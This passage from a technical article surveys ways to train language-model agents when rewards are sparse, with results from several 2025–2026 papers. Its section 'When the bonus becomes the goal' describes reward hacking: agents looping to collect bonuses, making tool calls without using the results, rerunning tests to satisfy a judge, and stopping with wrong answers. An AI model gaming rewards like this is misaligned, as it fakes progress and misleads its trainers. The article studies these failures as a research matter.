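Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined task ordering with some help from a teacher. They first measured how many attempts a model needed to solve each mathematics problem, up to 256. The model then learned from 20 of the teacher's worked solutions, half for problems it could barely solve and half for problems just out of reach. Next, it trained with GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeated this process three times.

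Across five models, this raised the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while plain training lowered it by 0.5. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved in total, and 226 of these became solvable. However, 38 problems that the base models had solved became unsolved.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the ordering from the effect of the teacher. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of Cai's models, built for long reasoning, initially solved only 15% of the problems in a standard mathematics set on a single attempt. Yang found that smaller reasoning models were right 85% to 91% of the time on the same set when they finished an answer. Cai's model may have been reaching its output limit before it finished, so part of its improvement could come from learning to finish within that limit.

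An easier task is more like a subgoal for the trainer, who wants the model to learn one skill before another. The agent doesn't pass through the easier task on the way to the final goal, so the task isn't a subgoal in the strict sense. The trainer needs to know enough about the final task to choose a useful skill.

### Starting from partial solutions and hints

The trainer can also keep the same task and start the model partway through. Suppose a model gets each action in the house right 70% of the time. When rollouts start at the front door, about 11% of groups of eight contain a win. If the trainer starts every rollout at the key, with the first eight actions already done, the figure rises to 89%. Once the model has mastered the last four actions, the trainer can move the start back to the lantern, and finally to the front door.

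*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) applies this idea to reasoning problems by giving the model the beginning of a known solution to finish. The software adjusts how much of the solution to reveal for each problem, so that some rollouts succeed and others fail. The training signal from a group is strongest when half succeed. On a set of hard problems, plain GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts, and many of the rest became useful for training once the model had part of the solution.

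Of these remedies, starting from a partial solution is the most like using a milestone, because the agent begins at an intermediate state on the way to the goal. But someone must already have solved the problem, whereas Go-Explore finds such states without an existing solution.

A hint gives the model information, such as a subgoal or a method, rather than a head start. The model eventually has to succeed without the hint, and there is only weak evidence that it learns to. Yang's comparison included two training recipes that use hints, QuestA and KnowRL. Problems that the model could solve only after training added at most 1.8 points to either recipe's score.

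Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved. The experiment tested five ways of giving the model details of the physical setup, such as which principle applies and which quantities matter. This help changed the model's behaviour during training, but none of the five clearly beat plain GRPO on new problems. The experiment was small, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from better hints or longer training.

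### Exploring over plans

Known solutions and suitable easier tasks aren't always available. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, published by Apple researchers in March 2026, tries to make success more likely by varying what the agent aims to do across the rollouts in a group.

Trainers usually vary rollouts by raising the model's temperature setting, which makes its choice of words more random but doesn't necessarily lead to different results. In one phone task, the agent had to save a note as a text file, which meant opening a menu to change the file type. Researchers sampled 16 actions from the same screen. With ordinary sampling, the agent tapped slightly different spots on the file name, none of which opened the menu.

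Strategy-guided exploration makes three changes to the way the model generates rollouts:

1. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy for making progress towards the goal, then chooses an action that follows it.
2. The model writes the strategy at a high temperature and everything else at a lower one, 1.2 and 0.7 in most of the experiments. The strategies vary widely, while the actions still follow them fairly reliably.
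3. Some prompts include a strategy from an earlier rollout of the same task. If that strategy failed, the prompt asks for a different or better one, usually after a critique of what went wrong. If it succeeded, the model uses it for inspiration.

On the phone screen, this led the agent to tap several parts of the dialogue box, including the file-type menu. The reward still depends only on final success, and the model receives earlier strategies only during training.

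The researchers trained small Qwen models in four environments: hard programming problems, phone apps in AndroidWorld, household chores for a simulated robot, and AppWorld. The table gives single-attempt success rates on tasks not used in training.

| Environment | Before training | Plain GRPO | Strategy-guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone apps | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
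| Household chores | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| AppWorld | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

The prompt for plain GRPO also asked for a strategy before each action, so the extra gains came from the mixed temperatures and the earlier strategies, which made the new strategies differ from one another. In the programming environment, GRPO did about equally well with and without the request for a strategy, so asking for one made little difference by itself.

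The programming tasks also provide evidence that the trained model gained new abilities. The base model solved 69% of the 606 training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. Strategy-guided exploration reached a single-attempt success rate of 73%, compared with 64% for the best competing method. To average 73%, the trained model must at least sometimes solve about 24 problems that the base model never solved. The trained model also passed the base model's ceiling on the household chores, but on the phone apps and AppWorld it did so only when it had several attempts.

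The base model's 2,048 attempts were independent, though, so none could draw on strategies or test results from earlier attempts. With that information, the base model might have solved some of the remaining problems without training. A fairer comparison would give it the same feedback from its failed attempts.

In a further experiment, the researchers selected 144 programming problems that Qwen3-4B had failed to solve in 256 attempts, then trained the larger Qwen3-8B on them. Qwen3-8B may have been able to solve some of these problems before training. Removing either the mixed temperatures or the earlier strategies made training less effective, and failed strategies helped more than successful ones. A model with 600 million parameters stayed close to 0% with or without the method, probably because it couldn't write or follow useful strategies.

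The method takes more time because the model writes a strategy before every action. The high temperature also lowers the untrained model's success rate on a single attempt, though it raises the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

Some of these strategies are subgoals the agent sets for itself, such as opening the file-type menu. Others, especially in programming, are methods, such as using a particular search algorithm. Neither kind is a milestone, because no program checks whether the agent has carried out its strategy. An agent that opens the right menu and then makes a mistake still scores zero, and if the other rollouts in its group also fail, GRPO provides no training signal for the correct step.

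## Does rewarding intermediate steps help training, and what can it distort?

One remedy is to reward correct intermediate steps. If opening the file-type menu earned a fraction of a point, a group of failed rollouts would no longer all score zero, and the algorithm could learn from the better ones. But someone has to decide which steps deserve a reward, and the agent may pursue those rewards instead of the final goal.

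### Milestones, step scores and turn-level credit

The simplest dense reward is one that rewards the agent for reaching milestones. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to fix bugs in real software. The agent's score rose only from 4% to 4.2% when it earned a reward just for passing every test, but it rose to 22% when the reward was the share of tests passed. When tests written by language models replaced the real ones, the score reached only 7.2% or 9.3%, depending on which model wrote them.

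The scores in this experiment appear to be the share of tests passed, and the most successful reward was based on the same measure. They show that the agent learned to pass more tests, but not how many bugs it fixed completely.

More frequent rewards don't always help. Wang and Ammanabrolu also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simple TextWorld games using PPO, an older method that trains a second network. The model won 29% of games before training. It won 41% after training with a reward only for finishing, 29% with a reward about every three steps, and 58% with a reward at almost every step. With another algorithm, RLOO, it won 55% with either of the more frequent rewards and 35% with the reward only for finishing.

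Many useful steps have no test, so a second form of dense reward uses a learned model to score them. In mathematics, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that a model trained on judgements of individual steps was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final results. Scorers for agents can use information that the agent doesn't have. The scorer in *SWEET-RL* (2025), for example, has access to a reference solution during training. The web agent described below learns from a scorer that estimates how much of a task is complete.

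Turn-level credit divides the reward for a whole rollout among the agent's individual actions. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing actions taken from the same state. Rollouts of one task often pass through the same web page or room several times, so the comparison needs no extra rollouts.

Suppose an agent is on a page of search results in WebShop. In one rollout, it clicks the wrong product, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it, which earns 1 point. In another, it goes to the next page of results and never finds the product. The method discounts a reward by, say, 10% for each step it takes to arrive. The click on the right product, one step before the purchase, is worth 0.9. The click on the wrong product, three steps before the purchase, is worth 0.73, and going to the next page is worth zero. Plain GRPO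 would give both clicks in the successful rollout the same credit.

Feng and colleagues report gains over GRPO of more than 12% in ALFWorld and more than 9% in WebShop. But their method only divides up an existing reward, so if every rollout in a group scores zero, every action gets zero credit.

### Subgoals for a web agent

In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) used subgoals to guide an agent at run time and to reward one in training. They tested their agents on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on sites such as a shop, a forum and the code-hosting service GitLab. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in almost half of its attempts because it got stuck partway and repeated the same actions.

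The same model wrote the subgoals, given the task, the current state of the website and a few examples for each kind of site. For a request to review a to-do list on GitLab and open the first item, the subgoals were to log in, go to the to-do page, review the list and open the item. The researchers revised the examples until the subgoals predicted success well.

To check this, they compared the share of subgoals an agent completed in each attempt with the final result. The share had an AUROC of 0.84, which means that if you pick one successful and one failed attempt at random, there is an 84% chance that the successful one completed a larger share of its subgoals, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score would get 0.5.

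The subgoals worked less well as strict requirements. Attempts that completed every subgoal succeeded 79% of the time, but only 60% of successful attempts had completed them all. In the other 40%, the agent found another route or the checker missed a subgoal. A reward that required every subgoal would have penalised these successes. The attempts came from an agent trained with these rewards, so the subgoals might predict success less well for other agents.

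At run time, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed its past actions and the current page at each step, marked the subgoals it had completed and planned for the next one. This raised its success rate from 23.0% to 32.1%, about 15 more tasks. It got stuck less often (39.9% of attempts, down from 48.4%) but stopped with a wrong result slightly more often (12.0%, up from 9.5%). Success also rose with the amount of reasoning per step, so some of the gain may come from extra thinking rather than the subgoals.

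MiRA, a training method developed by Wang and colleagues, first turns completed subgoals into a smooth measure of progress. If an agent completes the first of three subgoals at step 2 and the second at step 4, its progress is one third at step 2, one half at step 3 and two thirds at step 4. Progress then rises steadily to 1 at the end of the attempt. A network called the potential critic learns to predict this number from the task, the agent's past actions and the current page. The agent receives a small bonus whenever an action raises the predicted progress, as well as the usual reward for finishing. A separate critic estimates the chance of final success.

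The table compares MiRA with other ways of training two small open models. AWR, DigiRL and WebRL are reinforcement-learning methods that don't reward subgoals.

| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 20.6% | 30.9% |
| AWR | 28.5% | — |
| DigiRL | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| WebRL | 38.8% | 35.1% |
| MiRA without the potential critic | — | about 35% |
| MiRA | — | 43.0% |

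Gemma scored 6.4% before any of this training, so more than half of its total improvement came from imitating demonstrations. The potential critic added about 8 points. MiRA still led the version without subgoals by 7.5 points when each agent had eight attempts at a task, so the subgoals did more than make the agent more consistent at tasks it could already do.

However, the potential critic gave the agent some of a larger model's knowledge of websites as well as a denser reward, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the subgoals and checked whether agents had completed them. The other methods didn't have that help. To separate the two effects, researchers could train the critic on progress measured without the larger model, for example by programs that check each website's database.

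MiRA also can't help an agent that fails before it reaches the first subgoal. There is no progress to reward, so the problem of sparse rewards returns.

### When the bonus becomes the goal

Suppose opening the chest in the house earns 1 point and the trainer adds 0.1 each time the agent picks up the key. The agent can drop the key and pick it up again, and an attempt can last 40 actions. If the agent opens the chest as soon as it can, it earns 1.1 points. But it could earn 2.5 points by getting the key in eight actions, dropping it and picking it up 14 more times, and then opening the chest with its last four actions. With a bonus above 0.5, the agent would score highest by never opening the chest, because it could use those four actions for two more pickups, which would earn more than 1 point.

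*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) recounts a very similar, well-known case from before language-model agents. An agent in a boat-racing game earned rewards for collecting items as well as for winning. It went round in circles collecting the same items and never finished the race.

The trainer could stop the loop by rewarding only the first pickup. But this would still reward the agent for fetching a key it doesn't need, or for ignoring a shorter route that doesn't require one.

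Language-model agents can exploit partial rewards by taking steps that only look like good work. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes what it calls "tool-call hacking" as prevalent in agents trained to research questions. These agents call a tool as required but don't really use what it returns. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that might run a search and then guess the answer from what it already knew.

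*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a reward for good working habits, such as repeatedly fixing and retesting a program. A language model helps judge whether the agent has done this, but the agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command repeatedly without fixing anything. The paper therefore adds a second set of checks that subtract points for actions such as repeating commands or running commands that do nothing. These checks never add points, so the agent can't earn extra reward from them.

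It's less clear how often agents do these things or how many tasks they fail as a result.

Another precaution is to keep partial rewards small. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives an agent 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, up to a total of 1. Success is worth 1 and failure −1, so even a failure with the maximum bonus scores less than a success with no bonus.

A capped bonus for tool calls works when a group of rollouts contains both successes and failures. But if every rollout fails, the number of tool calls may be the main difference between their scores. A group-relative method would then train the agent to make more calls, whether or not they were useful. The cap stops the bonus from outweighing success, but the bonus has the most influence when no rollout succeeds.

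Rewards for the final result can be exploited too. After training with MiRA, Gemma got stuck in about 21% of attempts, compared with 33% after imitation alone. But it stopped with a wrong result more often than before, in about 31% of attempts. Wang and colleagues saw this tendency in all the agents they trained. They attribute it to the large reward for success and to a language-model judge that often checked whether the agent had reached the right page but not whether its answer was correct.

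### Bonuses that cancel out

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a kind of bonus that doesn't change which behaviour is best. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which should be higher when the agent is closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it earns

γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1. The lower it is, the less later rewards count. If γ is 1, the bonus is the change in potential. Dropping the key then subtracts the same amount that picking it up added, so the agent gains nothing by doing it repeatedly.

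To see why the best behaviour stays the same, add up the bonuses over a rollout that passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s_T*. A bonus earned after *t* steps counts γ^*t* times as much as an immediate one, so the sum is

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁)] + … + [γ^*T* Φ(*s_T*) − γ^(*T*−1) Φ(*s*_{*T*−1})]

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

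γ^*T* Φ(*s_T*) − Φ(*s*₀)

If the potential is zero at every ending, the sum of the bonuses is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonuses therefore change the total reward of every way of acting by the same amount, so whatever was best without them is still best.

But the same cancellation limits how much these bonuses can help. In the house, let the potential be 0 at the start, 1/3 when the agent has the lantern, 2/3 when it also has the key, and 0 when the attempt ends. With γ = 1, the bonuses are:

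| Attempt | At the lantern | At the key | At the end | Sum of bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails before the lantern | — | — | 0 | 0 |
| Gets the lantern, then fails | +1/3 | — | −1/3 | 0 |
| Gets the key, then fails | +1/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Opens the chest | +1/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 | 0 |

GRPO compares the total rewards of whole rollouts. Eight failed rollouts would all have the same total with or without these bonuses, even if some reached the key and others went wrong at the first step, so the algorithm would still learn nothing from them. The guarantee rules out bonuses that make one failed attempt score higher than another, because they would encourage the higher-scoring kind of failure.

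One way around the problem is to judge each action by its immediate bonus, before later bonuses cancel it. Picking up the key raises the potential by a third, and the trainer can credit the action for this even if the attempt fails. MiRA does this in part, by combining an estimate based on the next step with the sum of all later rewards. That sum wouldn't be enough by itself, because once the agent has the lantern, the remaining bonuses in the house add up to −1/3 whatever it does next.

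The other way is to give up the guarantee. MiRA also gives it up, because its bonus leaves out γ, its potential critic changes during training, and progress doesn't return to zero when an attempt fails. An attempt that fails near the end can therefore earn more total reward than one that fails at the start. Wang and colleagues accept that their bonuses don't meet the strict conditions for the guarantee.

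*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) shows how partial rewards without the guarantee can keep training going. Dou trained a small model to answer questions by reading evidence over several turns. With GRPO and a reward only for the final result, the model improved at first, then began to break the required output format in every response. Every rollout received the same penalty of −2, so the algorithm had no way to correct the problem. Dou then rewarded each reading turn by how much it raised the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigned to the correct answer. This made rewards vary between rollouts, and training didn't stall. The method requires the trainer to know the correct answer in advance, which is easier for factual questions than for open-ended tasks.

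### Turning the order of subgoals into rewards

Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, built a potential out of the order of a task's subgoals. The learner is a small neural network that finds its way through mazes. It learns only from recorded attempts and can't try anything new during training. Before training, a language model receives a description of the maze, lists the subgoals in order, and provides a rule that assigns every position to a stage from 1 to *K*. The potential of a state at step *t* is

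Φ = −(*t*/*T*) · (1/*k*)

where *T* is the maximum number of steps and *k* is the current stage. The potential falls as time passes and rises when the agent reaches a later stage, so the agent does best to move through the stages quickly.

In two simple grid worlds, every method Gu and colleagues tested found the shortest route, but STO-RL needed fewer rounds of training. They then used two mazes where the agent pushes a ball with continuous forces. The table shows how often each method reached the goal in 100 trials.

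| Method | U-shaped maze | Medium maze |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded attempts | 49% | 51% |
| IQL, with a reward only at the goal | 24% | 17% |
| Imitation, with the same subgoals as STO-RL | 21% | 58% |
| HIQL, which learns its own subgoals | 47% | 38% |
| STO-RL | 68% | 55% |

STO-RL uses IQL as its learning algorithm, so comparing those two rows shows the effect of the added rewards most clearly. STO-RL succeeded roughly three times as often as IQL in both mazes. In the medium maze, imitation did about as well as STO-RL but took an average of 407 steps, compared with 381 for STO-RL. The language models sometimes placed subgoals in dead ends but got most of the order right, and STO-RL still worked fairly well with subgoals from four models.

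About half the recorded attempts had reached the goal, so the experiment shows that ordered subgoals can help a learner make better use of existing successes, but not that they help it reach the goal for the first time.

STO-RL's potential isn't zero at the end of an attempt. Ignoring discounting, an attempt that runs out of time in the first stage gets a total bonus of −1, and one that runs out in the third stage gets −1/3, so the learner can distinguish early failures from late ones. Gu and colleagues present the bonus as leaving the best policy unchanged, but the cancellation that guarantees this requires every ending to have the same potential. If chance affected the outcome, the agent might prefer a safe route that reliably stalled at a late stage to a risky one that sometimes reached the goal.

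### The case for rewarding only the outcome

Rewarding only the final result reinforces what the trainer wants, provided the test is sound. The trainer doesn't have to guess which steps matter, and the agent can find a route that nobody expected. Wrong guesses can hurt performance. In *SCOPE*, the agent trained on partly wrong subgoals did much worse than the one with no subgoals.

Reasonable-looking step rewards can fail too. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained agents to handle airline customers' requests. The first set of step rewards paid 1 point for an action in the reference solution, 0.3 for looking up information, and 0.1 for other changes to a booking. These are the results for a model with 30 billion parameters:

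| Training | Requests handled correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0% |
| GRPO, final result only | 54.0% |
| Turn-level method, final result only | 68.0% |
| Turn-level method, first set of step rewards | 54.0% |
| Revised method, adjusted step rewards | 69.5% |

Lookups were about equally common in successful and failed attempts, so rewarding them didn't help the algorithm distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Other changes to a booking were more common in failures. Modecrua and colleagues therefore cut the reward for lookups to zero and replaced the reward for other changes with a penalty.

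The 14-point difference between the final-result reward and the first set of step rewards makes the step rewards look worse than they were. Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of it to a lower learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. The rewards may account for only about 4 points. After the adjustments, training with step rewards scored 1.5 points higher than training with the final result alone, a difference of three conversations out of 200.

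Step rewards seem to matter more when a task requires several dependent steps. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) trained a search system that earned a reward each turn for improving its answer. Without these rewards, its average performance fell 3.9% on questions that needed one piece of information and 15.2% on questions that required combining several.

Theory offers a more general defence of outcome-only rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared two learners with the same recorded attempts. One learner knows the reward for every step, and the other knows only the total for each attempt. The second can look for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals. Jia and colleagues proved that its error in predicting how well a given policy will do is at most about

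*H*^(3/2) · √(*C* · log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*)

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of recorded attempts, |*R*| is the number of possible reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. *C* measures how well the data cover the policy. If the policy takes some action in some state ten times as often as the recorded attempts do, *C* is at least 10.

A learner that sees only total rewards may need more data, but the extra data grows polynomially with the number of steps, not exponentially. This is possible because different attempts pass through the same states. If two attempts reach the same room by different routes and then do the same things, the difference in their totals must come from the routes.

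Language-model agents often don't meet this condition. If an agent's state is its whole history, two attempts that differ at the first step never reach the same state again, and *C* can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Jia and colleagues point this out for models where each piece of text they write counts as an action. In the house, if the records came from an agent acting at random, *C* would be 16.8 million for the policy that opens the chest.

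The theorem also doesn't cover what a milestone adds, because it compares a reward that arrives in parts with the sum of those parts. In the house, the true reward for each of the first eleven actions is zero, so seeing the reward for every step would give a learner no more information than seeing only the total. A bonus for the lantern adds information from someone who already knows that the lantern matters.

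Outcome-only learning can also be much harder when the agent has to collect its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm that learns efficiently from total rewards alone when a limited set of data can cover everything the agent might do. But they also constructed a two-step problem where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward function if the agent sees only the total reward, and polynomially if it sees the reward for each step.

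Jia and colleagues also found that using an action's advantage as the step reward preserves the best policy. The advantage is how much the action improves the expected result if some fixed policy chooses the actions after it. When actions have predictable effects, this is the same as using the fixed policy's expected result as the potential. For an agent that picks the right action in the house 70% of the time, the chance of opening the chest is 1.4% at the front door, 5.8% at the lantern and 24% at the key. The trainer can estimate these chances by running attempts from each point, without deciding in advance that the lantern or the key is important. But if the agent never succeeds from any of the points tested, every estimate is zero, so the trainer has no progress to reward.
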